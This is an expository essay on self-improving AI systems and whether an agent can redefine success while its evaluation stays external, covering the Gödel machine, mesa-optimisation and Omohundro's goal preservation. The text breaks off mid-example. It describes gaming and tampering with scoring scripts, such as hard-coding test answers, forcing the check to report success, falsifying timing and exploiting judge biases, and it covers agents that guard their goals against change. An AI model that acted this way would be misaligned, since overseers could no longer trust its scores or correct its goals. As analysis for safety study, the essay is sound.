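# Self-improving AI systems and the fixed objective problem: can an agent redefine success while its evaluation stays external?

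## The parts of a self-improving AI system

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes its own code, prompts, tools or weights (the learned numbers inside a model) and keeps some of the changes. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". By the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO was storing its own problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could rewrite and test. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules, and so decided what counted as better.

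Most self-improving AI systems now consist of a large language model and a scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent, which repeatedly acts towards a goal and observes the result. Ren and colleagues classify self-improvement by whether the model or the scaffold changes. Editing the scaffold is quicker and easier to undo than retraining the model, which is slow and costly and has broad effects.

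Either way, the change has to last. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning during use, which changes the system's state, from spending extra computation on a problem, which typically has no lasting effect on the system. A model that writes five drafts and submits the best one is unchanged afterwards. If it saves a note on why the other four failed, and the note helps next time, it has improved itself in a small way.

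### The improvement loop

A small invented example shows how the process runs. Take a coding agent whose scaffold sits in a single file, `agent.py`. The file holds the agent's instructions, the code for its tools, and a routine that suggests edits to the file itself. A separate script, `score.py`, sets the agent ten programming tasks and counts how many it solves. The current version solves four. A small outside program, the runner, then works through five steps:

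1. It calls the agent's edit routine on the record of failed tasks, and the routine proposes a change to `agent.py`.
2. It applies the change to a copy of the file.
3. It runs the copy on the ten tasks.
4. It calls `score.py`, which returns a number.
5. If the number is higher than the current version's, the copy takes over. Otherwise the runner deletes it.

Then the loop starts again. Suppose an edit adds an instruction for the agent to run its code before submitting, and the score rises to six. The system keeps that edit. The next edit shortens the instructions and the score falls to five, so the system discards it.

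Real loops can be nearly this simple. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch", in which an agent changes the code that trains a small language model and then trains the model for a few minutes. It keeps the change only if the model's prediction error on validation data drops. Over about 700 experiments, the agent found roughly 20 changes that transferred, and it cut the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

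Other designs split the work among more components. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a proposer writes candidate edits, a selector chooses among them, and both read a record of earlier attempts. For each chosen edit, the record includes a forecast, made before the evaluation, of which tasks the edit would fix. The record also keeps edits that made things worse.

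### What a designer can open or lock

The loop has five parts that matter for what follows, and a designer can make each one editable or fixed independently of the rest.

| Part | What it does | In the ten-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-solving code | Produces answers | Instructions and tools in `agent.py` |
| Modification procedure | Writes the proposed changes | The edit routine in `agent.py` |
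| Task set | Supplies the problems | The ten tasks |
| Evaluator | Applies a criterion and returns a verdict | `score.py` |
| Selection rule | Turns verdicts into decisions about what to keep | The runner's "keep if higher" |

The system's generative rules are its task-solving code, which produces its behaviour, and its modification procedure, which produces its next modifications. The task set, the evaluator and the selection rule together determine which versions survive, so locking only one of them gives weak protection. An agent that cannot edit `score.py` but can choose its own tasks may replace ten hard problems with ten easy ones. If an agent can edit the runner, it may keep any version it likes regardless of the score.

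An AI system can edit much of itself while the standard it is judged by stays fixed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can change how it does tasks by adding a line to its own instructions telling it to run tests first. It can change how it learns by revising the rule that picks which past solutions it trains on, so that later training includes more corrected examples of missed tests. It can also rewrite the procedure that revises such rules, replacing a direct adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Under the paper's definition, self-improvement is recursive when the system rewrites this revision procedure and then uses the new one in later rounds. In all three cases, the task objective and acceptance criteria are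 fixed from outside.

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call a change to the evaluator or the definition of success a "criterion change". They count it separately from lasting changes to the system and from changes to the part that proposes improvements.

### Objectives, rewards and tests

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed; in a modern agent, the model and the scaffold jointly determine it. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. A reward is a number the agent receives while it learns or acts, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that brings more of it. Unlike utility, which depends on the events themselves, reward reaches the agent through a channel, and it is possible to interfere with that channel without changing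 the events.

The internal objective is the goal the agent uses to choose actions or edits. The external criterion is the standard that people or programs use to decide which versions to keep, and the agent can't change it. In the example, `agent.py` might contain the line "solve as many tasks as you can", while the runner applies the criterion "more tasks solved according to `score.py`". These happen to agree. Now suppose an edit changes the line to "write the shortest program you can", and the new version happens to solve seven tasks. The runner keeps it. The edit has changed the internal objective but not the external criterion, and nothing in the loop detects this because the runner compares only scores.

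A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. When a loop uses the same benchmark repeatedly, the recorded scores start to overstate the agent's ability. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated what score a loop would record if none of its proposals helped. With 99 useless proposals and independent random error in each score, the loop accepts about four of them on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the recorded score ends about 2.5 standard deviations above its starting point, with no change in real ability. For an agent with an even chance of passing each of ten tasks, the recorded score would climb from about five to nearly nine. Errors in real loops are rarely independent, so these figures are a reference point rather than a forecast.

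Designers therefore use a held-out test, made up of tasks that the loop never shows the agent during improvement and that serve only to check the final result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) combines such a test with a fixed evaluation budget, so that a gain cannot come from extra computing power. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 54 report results on tasks that played no part in selection.

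### Four kinds of access to the scoring script

The ten-task example changes character depending on what the agent can do with `score.py`.

If the evaluation script runs on another machine, out of the agent's reach, and returns only a single number, then, luck aside, the agent has to solve more tasks to raise that number. But isolating the script does not correct the designer's omissions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes an evaluator that rewards a coding agent for finishing tasks but does not account for violations of its permissions. Such an evaluator may accept an unsafe repair, and if it never changes, it may keep favouring unsafe repairs in later rounds.

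If the agent can read the script, it can learn what the script checks. For example, task seven might compare the program's output with stored answers for three inputs. The agent can put those answers into a lookup table and pass without solving the problem. This is called gaming, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The script is intact and anyone who reruns it gets the same score, but testing the program on new inputs would expose the trick.

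An agent with write access can replace the comparison with a line that always reports success. The score rises from six to ten out of ten, so the runner keeps the new version. This is tampering, which means raising the score by altering the evaluator or its input. It also prevents the loop from accepting any later version, since none can beat ten. Some edits do improve the evaluator. If the script has a bug that rejects a correct answer, an agent that repairs it makes the measurement better. But repairs and sabotage both raise the score, and the runner has no other information to tell them apart. As *Recursive Self-Improvement* puts it, "the score stops being evidence" once the agent can edit the evaluator.

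Finally, the agent may write the evaluation script itself, because the designer supplied none. Tampering then loses its plain meaning, as there is no earlier standard to corrupt. The danger is that an agent that misreads a task will write wrong code and then a test that accepts it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this pattern in tests written by models. It also describes CoSPlay, a method that develops a population of programs and a population of tests side by side and uses each to find faults in the other. If the agent rewrites its tests every round, a six from one round and an eight from the next are not on the same scale, and scores can rise only because the tests changed.

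One remedy is an anchor, a fixed set of human-labelled or objectively checked cases that the designer uses to score the evaluator itself. In this example, the anchor could be thirty old solutions that a programmer has marked right or wrong. The runner would accept a new `score.py` only if its results matched the programmer's marks at least as often as the old script's did.

### Self-improvement in late 2026

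Working systems often mix these arrangements. RSI Bench, which Scale AI released on 2 December 2026, lets agents run a validation script as often as they like but keeps the real test hidden. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from AI research and development, such as choosing training data or building better evaluators. Each task comes with a working baseline and a limit on computing time. When the attempt ends, only the submission goes into a clean environment for scoring. Before adding a task to the benchmark, the designers also have agents try to break its grader, and they treat any exploit that works as a defect to fix.

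The score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the agent closes. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 points of an 89-point gap, so it scores 71%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest average of the 13 models across all 45 tasks, at 29.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averages 27.4%. No model averages more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

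Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The 29.7% score supports that, but it is hard to interpret as a share of what a good human team would achieve, because a perfect result is not always possible. The agents also do not inherit what they build, so the benchmark tests a skill that the self-improvement loop needs, but not the loop itself. Progress is still quick. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before its successor, scored 24.9%.

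Inside the companies, where people direct the work, the effect already looks larger. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

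Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Evidence for a better improver is particularly limited. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only four of the 26 studies claiming a better improver ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on the same budget.

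Nearly all of this work keeps the standard of success fixed. Chen, Wang and Qu mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed anchor. Almost every paper they surveyed is about bounded self-refinement. In this sense, *Recursive Self-Improvement* can state that agents may edit a prompt, a tool or a piece of scaffold but "can't redefine success".

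Most designers have built systems that can't change their own evaluation, but some have built systems that can. In 14 of the 90 studies in the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the system changes its own evaluator, scoring rubric or tests, and eight of those studies report no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. Definitions of self-improving systems don't rule out such changes either. Pu and colleagues include the objective function and the criteria for judging a model among the things a self-improving system might in principle revise, although their own worked example holds the acceptance criteria fixed.

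Suppose a designer lets the system edit every line of `agent.py`, including the code that writes the next edit, but says nothing about `score.py`. If the system can change every rule it uses to generate edits, can it also change the criterion used to score them?

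## What it can mean for an agent to redefine success

Whether an agent can change the criterion behind `score.py` depends on what counts as changing it. The phrase "redefining success" covers five different things:

1. The agent adopts a new internal objective, so that it chooses its actions or edits by a different goal.
2. The agent keeps its goal but changes its progress measure, the quantity it uses to estimate how close it is to the goal.
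3. The agent games the criterion by meeting its wording in a way the designer did not intend.
4. The agent tampers with the evaluator, or with what the evaluator sees.
5. The agent gets the owner of the criterion, meaning whoever is entitled to set it, to change it.

Only the fifth replaces the standard itself, which is the programmer's idea of success. A programmer who discovers a tampered script will restore the old one, because that idea has not changed. If the agent has persuaded the programmer to adopt a new idea of success, the programmer will see no reason to reverse the change.

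### When the evaluator is out of reach

Even if `score.py` runs on a separate machine and returns one number per round, the agent can still adopt a new goal, as it did when an edit told it to write the shortest program it could. The score limits which goals survive, since a version that aims to leave every task unfinished scores zero and disappears. Tom Everitt and colleagues have proved theorems on the separate question of whether an agent would choose to change its own goal.

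The agent can also change its progress measure, and often it should. One external score per round is slow feedback, so the agent might write thirty quick tests and count how many its programs pass. If it later replaces the tests with a check that the program runs without crashing, it will overestimate its progress until the next external score arrives.

An agent that changes its measure of success can end up changing its goal too. If it still aims to solve tasks, it will drop its thirty tests once it finds that they accept wrong programs. If it keeps maximising the tests after finding this out, they have become its goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, distinguish terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which are means to an end. They point out that reward functions often mix the two because people build in their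 beliefs about how best to get what they want, so a designer can confuse means with ends before the agent has done anything.

Isolation makes gaming harder but does not prevent it, because scores still give the agent information about the evaluation. For example, task seven might require a program that answers yes or no, with a script that always checks the same three inputs, which are listed in the task description. There are only eight possible sets of answers, so an agent that submits a different set each round, and changes nothing else, will find the right one within eight rounds without writing a program that works on any other input. When the evaluator is a language model acting as judge, the agent can instead exploit the judge's preferences, for example by writing longer code comments if the judge favours them. Ren and colleagues warn that an agent may over-optimise for the judge's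 hidden biases rather than the true objective.

Isolation can rule out only one item on the list, tampering, and only if the isolation covers everything the evaluator relies on. Suppose each task has a time limit and the agent's own machine measures how long each program took. The agent cannot change `score.py`, but it can slow the clock so that a program that ran over the limit appears to have met it.

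The remaining way for the agent to redefine success is persuasion. Locking the script doesn't prevent this, because its owner can still edit it. The agent might report that task nine is ambiguous, and the programmer might agree and rewrite it. This improves the criterion if the task really was ambiguous, but if the report was misleading, the agent has changed the standard without breaking any rule. The agent can also change the standard without intending to, since a programmer who sees forty versions in a row fail task nine may decide that the task is too hard and remove it.

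### Ashby's argument that no machine changes its own rule

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), disputed the common belief that a machine or an organism can change its own organisation by itself. By the argument in his *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), a machine cannot revise its own way of working at all, whatever files it can reach.

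Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a system from its present state to its next one. The notes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* outline the argument, and a little notation makes it exact. If *s* is the present state and *f* is the rule, the next state is *f*(*s*).

Suppose first that the machine seems to switch from rule *f*₁ to rule *f*₂ whenever it enters certain states. Then the single rule "apply *f*₁ in these states and *f*₂ in those" describes all of its behaviour, and that rule never changed.

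Now suppose an outside input *c* selects the rule, so that the next state is *f*<sub>c</sub>(*s*). This time the rule does change, but the change comes from the input rather than the machine.

We can reply by counting the device that supplies the input as part of the machine. The state is then the pair (*s*, *c*), and the next pair is *F*(*s*, *c*) = (*f*<sub>c</sub>(*s*), *g*(*s*, *c*)), where *g* is the rule the device uses to pick its next setting. *F* is fixed, so the enlarged machine has an unchanging rule, as the original did.

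Ashby distinguished two senses of "self-organizing". In the first, separate parts join to form a whole, which he called "perfectly straightforward". In the second, a machine changes itself "from a bad way of behaving to a good". *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes his conclusion about the second: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." A machine can only appear to change itself in this way, while a second machine coupled to it makes the change. Ashby had shown in a 1947 paper how the appearance can arise. Some variables stay constant for a long time and then jump, and an observer who leaves them out of the description will think that the rule itself has changed.

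The homeostat, Ashby's model of how a living thing adapts, had a few essential variables that needed to stay within a safe range. When a change in the surroundings pushed them out of range, an upper level of the machine reset the connections of the lower level at random. If the new connections brought the variables back into range, the homeostat survived. In terms of self-improving systems, the upper level is a modification procedure and the safe range is the criterion, which the procedure does not change.

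The argument seems to prove too much when applied to the coding agent, because it holds for every program. The Python interpreter treats `agent.py` as data. When the agent rewrites the file, the interpreter still executes Python by the same rules, so in Ashby's sense the agent has not changed its rule. The agent follows a fixed *F* whether it has full write access to `score.py` or none. The argument is sound, but it follows from how Ashby defines a rule, and it can't be used to distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one.

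It is useful because it requires anyone who reports that a system revised its own criterion to name both the part that made the revision and the part that was revised. Salvaggio similarly requires today's AI systems to have something that generates the signal driving improvement and something that changes that signal.

### Where the system ends

If every change comes from some part acting on another, then whether a system revised its own criterion depends on which parts belong to the system. For example, the programmer rewrites task nine after reading the agent's report. If the system is only `agent.py`, or `agent.py` with the runner and `score.py`, then someone outside the system changed the criterion. If the system is the whole project, including the programmer, then the same events count as the project revising its own criterion.

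Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, asks anyone discussing self-modification to first state where the system's boundary lies. A neural network, the same network together with the program that trains it, and a full automated pipeline are three different systems. When an outside trainer alters a network, the network has not modified itself. Drawing the boundary to include the trainer makes the change internal to a larger system, but gives the network no new abilities.

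In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen draw the stronger conclusion that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems rather than a kind of system. When scattered agents gather into a swarm, their positions become more orderly, but their velocities, which all started at zero, become less so. Whether the swarm has organised itself depends on whether the observer tracks positions or velocities.

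That goes too far for criteria, because the choice of boundary changes what people call an event but not who can write to which file. In Berrisford's example, two tennis players stop their match, agree on a new rule and start again. One can say that the players changed their own rules or that the match had its rules changed from outside, and it makes no difference which. But it matters a good deal whether one player could have changed the rule alone in the middle of a point.

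Koch sorts self-modifying systems by the deepest thing they change: nothing, a local rule, a control rule or modification procedure, or the criterion itself. Koch lists no uncontroversial artificial example of the last group, because designers, or a higher criterion that they hold fixed, generally govern changes to a reward function. This seems to conflict with the studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's census whose systems change their own evaluators. Much of the conflict depends on what counts as the criterion. If a fixed acceptance rule determines which new tests a system adopts, the final criterion stays the same even though the tests change. Studies that report no fixed outside reference are harder to reconcile with Koch's account.

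### The regress of evaluators

A system that changes its criterion for success needs some way to tell whether the new one is better. Koch calls this difficulty the "evaluative lock". If the system judges the new criterion by the old one, the old one remains the final standard. If it uses a third criterion, someone has to say what that criterion is and why it has authority, and the same question then arises about the third.

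A criterion can change, because it has to stay fixed only while it is being used to judge. Koch's principle is that the standard used to decide one change can become the target of the next. Criteria can therefore form a chain over time, in which each is used to approve its successor and is then replaced by it, so no endless stack of evaluators is needed at any one moment.

Such a chain can lead to any standard, however different from the original. Suppose the runner accepts a new `score.py` whenever it agrees with the current one on at least nine of ten old programs. If each revision reverses the verdict on a different program, every revision passes the check. After ten revisions, the script disagrees with the original on all ten programs, although no evaluator approved a large change. Showing that an evaluator approved every change is therefore much weaker than showing that the original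 standard still determined what counted as success.

Comparing each new script with an anchor, rather than with its predecessor, stops this drift. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that searches over its own evaluators but promotes a new one only after a check against known correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator. The designers chose to end the regress at this check. Koch also mentions a check that software allows but people cannot run on themselves, which is to let a copy work under the new criterion for a while and then judge the results by the old one.

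No arrangement of this kind can judge every proposed replacement correctly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a checker that compares the current agent with a proposed replacement and always answers yes or no. The checker is sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves all of them. The paper proves that no checker can be both if the agents are expressive enough to refer to themselves.

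The proof builds a replacement agent that contains the checker and starts by running the checker on itself. If the checker approves it, the replacement behaves exactly like the current agent, so the checker has approved something that is no improvement. If the checker rejects it, the replacement behaves like a better agent, so the checker has rejected a real improvement.

Adding a second checker to supervise the first does not help, because the two together form another program that outputs yes or no, so the proof applies to the pair as well. Ashby's enlarged machine fails for much the same reason. But useful checkers are still possible. A checker can be sound even if it rejects some good edits. And a script that runs ten tasks under a time limit can always correctly determine which version scored higher, as long as no one treats the result as a judgment of everything the program might do.

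### Natural selection and human goals

Evolution is a harder case, because it has no programmer and no script. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly or by helping relatives. People generally pursue other things, such as friendship, good food, interesting work and sex. They often use contraception, and some decide not to have children. Yet selection still makes traits more common when their carriers leave more descendants.

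The external criterion stayed the same while the internal objectives diverged from it. People did not rebel against an earlier goal, since our ancestors did not consciously pursue genetic fitness. Selection produced creatures that wanted things that used to go along with reproduction, and culture then added other wants. Through contraception and medicine, people have also changed the conditions under which selection works, and so which traits lead to more descendants. This resembles an agent in the coding example that can't change the runner's "keep if higher" rule but has replaced most of the ten tasks.

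Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use evolution to introduce the same possibility in machine learning. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a neural network for those that do well on the "base objective", the criterion used in training. Sometimes the network it finds is itself an optimiser with its own objective, which the paper calls the "mesa-objective".

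Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. Once training ends, the network's actions depend only on the mesa-objective.

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both score 1 in every maze, so the two can't be distinguished by any amount of training on such mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent still goes to a door, while the second navigates competently to a red object and scores 0.

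Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the training criterion and the learned objective the inner alignment problem, and the gap between the criterion and what the programmers wanted the outer alignment problem. Gaming exploits the outer gap. The inner gap can exist even when the criterion is perfect and no one has changed it.

The AI researcher Alex Turner took this further in a 2022 essay arguing that reward is not the optimization target. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. This does not necessarily make an agent want reward, although many people had assumed it would. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so its routines for recognising and moving rubbish grow stronger. That process does not automatically produce a robot that wants the button pressed.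 Selecting agents for high reward also selects, just as strongly, for everything that reliably goes along with high reward, such as tidying up.

The same argument applies to the self-improvement loop. The rule "keep if higher" favours anything that accompanies a higher score, and an interest in the score is only one such thing. People still disagree about how general the argument is. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Turner's essay was mainly about one family of them. Turner has also conceded that language models are trained on text about reward before reward-based training begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward for that training to strengthen.

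### How far the evolution analogy carries

Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but did not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Others have relied on it more heavily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that advanced AI will very probably destroy humanity, treats the fact that humans pursue goals other than genetic fitness as the main evidence that training will fail to give AI systems the goals we want.

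Pope (2023) gives the most detailed criticism of that inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead and methods for aligning it stop working. Among other objections, Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, since a person today learns from birth in the modern world. On this view, it is unsurprising that they behave differently, and the difference is not a case of a single system learning in one environment and then misbehaving in another.

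Pope also argues that evolution works on two levels, whereas AI training acts on the network directly. Evolution adjusts genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning. At a cautious two updates per second over 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes, and death erases nearly all of them. In the comments on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reader summarises another of Pope's points: early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for pursuing it, whereas human values appear throughout AI systems' training data.

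*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining the mechanism behind a finding does not cancel the finding as evidence. If humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously and well, everyone would have taken that as a good sign for AI, so the opposite finding must also count as some evidence. Calling modern humans a fresh training run is not comforting either, because it means that goals depend heavily on the details of the data and the conditions, and developers keep training new systems on new data. The reply adds that reproduction still acts on culture, as when monastic communities limited their own size, but that selection held culture in check better when culture changed slowly.

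Two other critics doubt that evolution failed at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own measure. It adds that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, the fossil record should contain the ruins of some. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution never selected for fitness, and that the analogy, properly read, suggests AI systems will mostly do what they were selected to do.

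Pope's argument about prediction is stronger. The human case doesn't show how often AI systems will acquire unintended goals, and evolution and AI training differ too much to infer a rate from it. But one clear case is enough to show that a criterion can stay unchanged and keep selecting while the things it selects pursue something else, and none of these objections refutes that case. The success of the human species doesn't refute it either, because an agent can score highly while pursuing a different goal, as the red-door maze shows.

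The self-improvement loop resembles evolution in some ways and AI training in others. Its runner keeps or discards whole versions according to a score, much as natural selection does. But the edits come from a model that can read the task description, and each version can inherit its predecessor's notes. The most important difference is probably how often the agent is scored. The ten-task runner scores it after every edit, so a new goal that hurts performance on those tasks rarely lasts more than a round. An agent that rewrites its own instructions a thousand times between scores is closer to humans, whose culture can change many times before selection has much effect.

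## Whether an agent would choose to change its own objective

When an agent rewrites itself between evaluations, no external score determines which goal it keeps, so the goal lasts only if the agent doesn't replace it. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, including its goal, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable agent would protect its goal, and Tom Everitt and colleagues later worked out mathematically when that is true.

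### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that acts in its surroundings while searching for proofs about itself. Its utility function is both its internal objective and the standard for accepting rewrites, so nothing outside the machine decides which version to keep.

In the usual case, utility is the total reward that the machine expects between now and the end of its life:

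*u*(*s*, *Env*) = *E*[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *s* is the machine's internal state, *Env* is the state of its surroundings, *r* is the reward at each moment, *T* is the last moment and *E* means the expected value. A designer can choose any other function that can be written formally, such as one that counts only the worst case.

The machine works through five steps:

1. The designer loads a set of axioms, which are statements that the machine may take as true. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what the initial code is, how the surroundings may respond, what each computation costs and what the utility function is. They also include arithmetic and probability theory.
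2. A proof searcher runs many short programs, each of which tries to build a proof. Programs with a higher starting probability get more time. In round ten, a program with a probability of 1/4 gets 256 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a single step.
3. Each program can write a candidate rewrite of the machine and build a proof about it. It can add only axioms, valid inferences and observations of the machine's own memory, so it can't insert a false step.
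4. The machine checks whether the proof ends in the "target theorem". This states that, from a given moment, running the rewrite yields more utility than leaving the code alone.
5. If it does, and the moment has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

While the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would make it 10% faster but use up memory needed for a far better rewrite it would find tomorrow. The target theorem is then false for the first rewrite, because waiting is better, so the machine waits. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem uses this idea to show that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is better, by its own utility function, than waiting for another.

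### Rewriting the utility function

The machine can replace its axioms with theorems that follow from them, for instance to speed up later proofs. It can also change its utility function and even the target theorem, but only if the new versions are "provably better according to the *old* ones". The target theorem refers to the current utility function, so the machine always uses that function to evaluate a proposed replacement.

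Schmidhuber considers a "bogus" utility function under which the machine would soon receive enormous rewards. Switching to it would score very well under the bogus function, but the machine uses its current function to decide whether to switch. It could accept a replacement that ranked outcomes exactly as before and took less time to compute, because the current function takes computing time into account. It would accept one that ranked outcomes differently only if the switch led to better results under the current function, which would require unusual circumstances.

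This rule also protects better against gradual drift than the chain of scoring scripts described earlier, in which each script checked only its immediate successor. The Gödel machine's utility covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, so a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for the later rewrites it leads to. A rewrite that would start a drift harmful to the current goal therefore cannot be validly proved useful.

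The rule protects the utility function but not the rewards that the function adds up. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms raises the total reward by 3 whenever a certain two-digit input reads 11. A machine that found a way to make its surroundings keep sending 11 would increase its utility without changing its goal. Schmidhuber accepts that if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

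### What the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof, and the machine, which accepts only rewrites it can prove useful, has to ignore them even with unlimited time. A real machine, with limited time and memory, would miss many more.

Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. That is true only of people who insist on proof, and programmers rarely do. Nobody has proved that a coding agent will solve more tasks if it is instructed to run its code first, but a few hundred test tasks can give good evidence. Later systems modelled on the Gödel machine accept test results in place of proofs, so they lose the guarantee that each change is an improvement.

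A machine faces a further difficulty when it hands over its future decisions to a new version of itself, because it needs a reason to trust that its successors will keep goals like its own. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this trust hard to justify.

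Suppose an agent takes only actions that it can prove safe in a formal system *S*, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule in *S*. The agent knows that *S* will prove each of the successor's actions safe, but to conclude that those actions are safe, it needs the general principle that whatever *S* proves safe is safe.

By Löb's theorem, the agent's formal system *S* can prove "if *S* proves this statement, then it is true" only when *S* already proves the statement. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor to deal with new situations. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than *S*, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

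Schmidhuber's optimality theorem guarantees the quality of any rewrite that the machine proves useful, but not that such proofs exist for rewrites that leave later decisions to a new proof searcher, so this obstacle remains. It applies to agents that require certainty. An agent that judges successors by their test results avoids it, but must accept that some of its judgments will be wrong.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

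The Gödel machine judges a new goal by its old one because Schmidhuber built it that way. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would come to do the same, unless their designers took care to prevent it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the example is an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist, who suggests that it should want to burn them. The argument has four premises:

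1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to do most for its goal.
2. It can change its own goal, and the change would affect everything it does afterwards.
3. It can predict the effects of its actions, so it can foresee that a version of itself that wants to burn books will burn them.
4. It judges that prediction by the goal it has now.

The agent rejects the suggestion to change its goal because a future full of burned books is a terrible result by its present goal. The later version would rate that future highly, but the agent doesn't use the later version's goal to decide.

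The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. An agent might want books to survive, or it might want its goals to succeed, whatever they are. The second kind of agent has a reason to adopt the easiest goal it can find.

Omohundro also argues that self-improving agents will turn vague goals into explicit utility functions, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. The argument for goal preservation doesn't depend on an explicit utility function. It requires only that the book-loving agent rank burned books below intact ones, and keep doing so while it considers the change.

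### Three ways to value a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. In the model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step *t*, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function *u*<sub>t+1</sub> that it will have at the next step. To keep its goal, it chooses the function it already has. Each utility function assigns a step a value between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up these values, multiplying by a factor γ < 1 for each step into the future.

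In the model, the agent can adopt any utility function at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what real agents can do. If an agent with this much freedom would leave its goal alone, a similar agent with less freedom would too.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and for winning. Its designer wants it to look for good moves. The agent finds a bug in the interface that lets it send the command `setAgentUtility("return 1")`. From then on, its utility function gives every situation the highest possible value.

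Suppose the agent expects to win 60 of its next 100 games, with each win worth one point and γ ignored. After the switch, it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, so assume it would win about one of those games. Whether it sends the command depends on how it calculates value.

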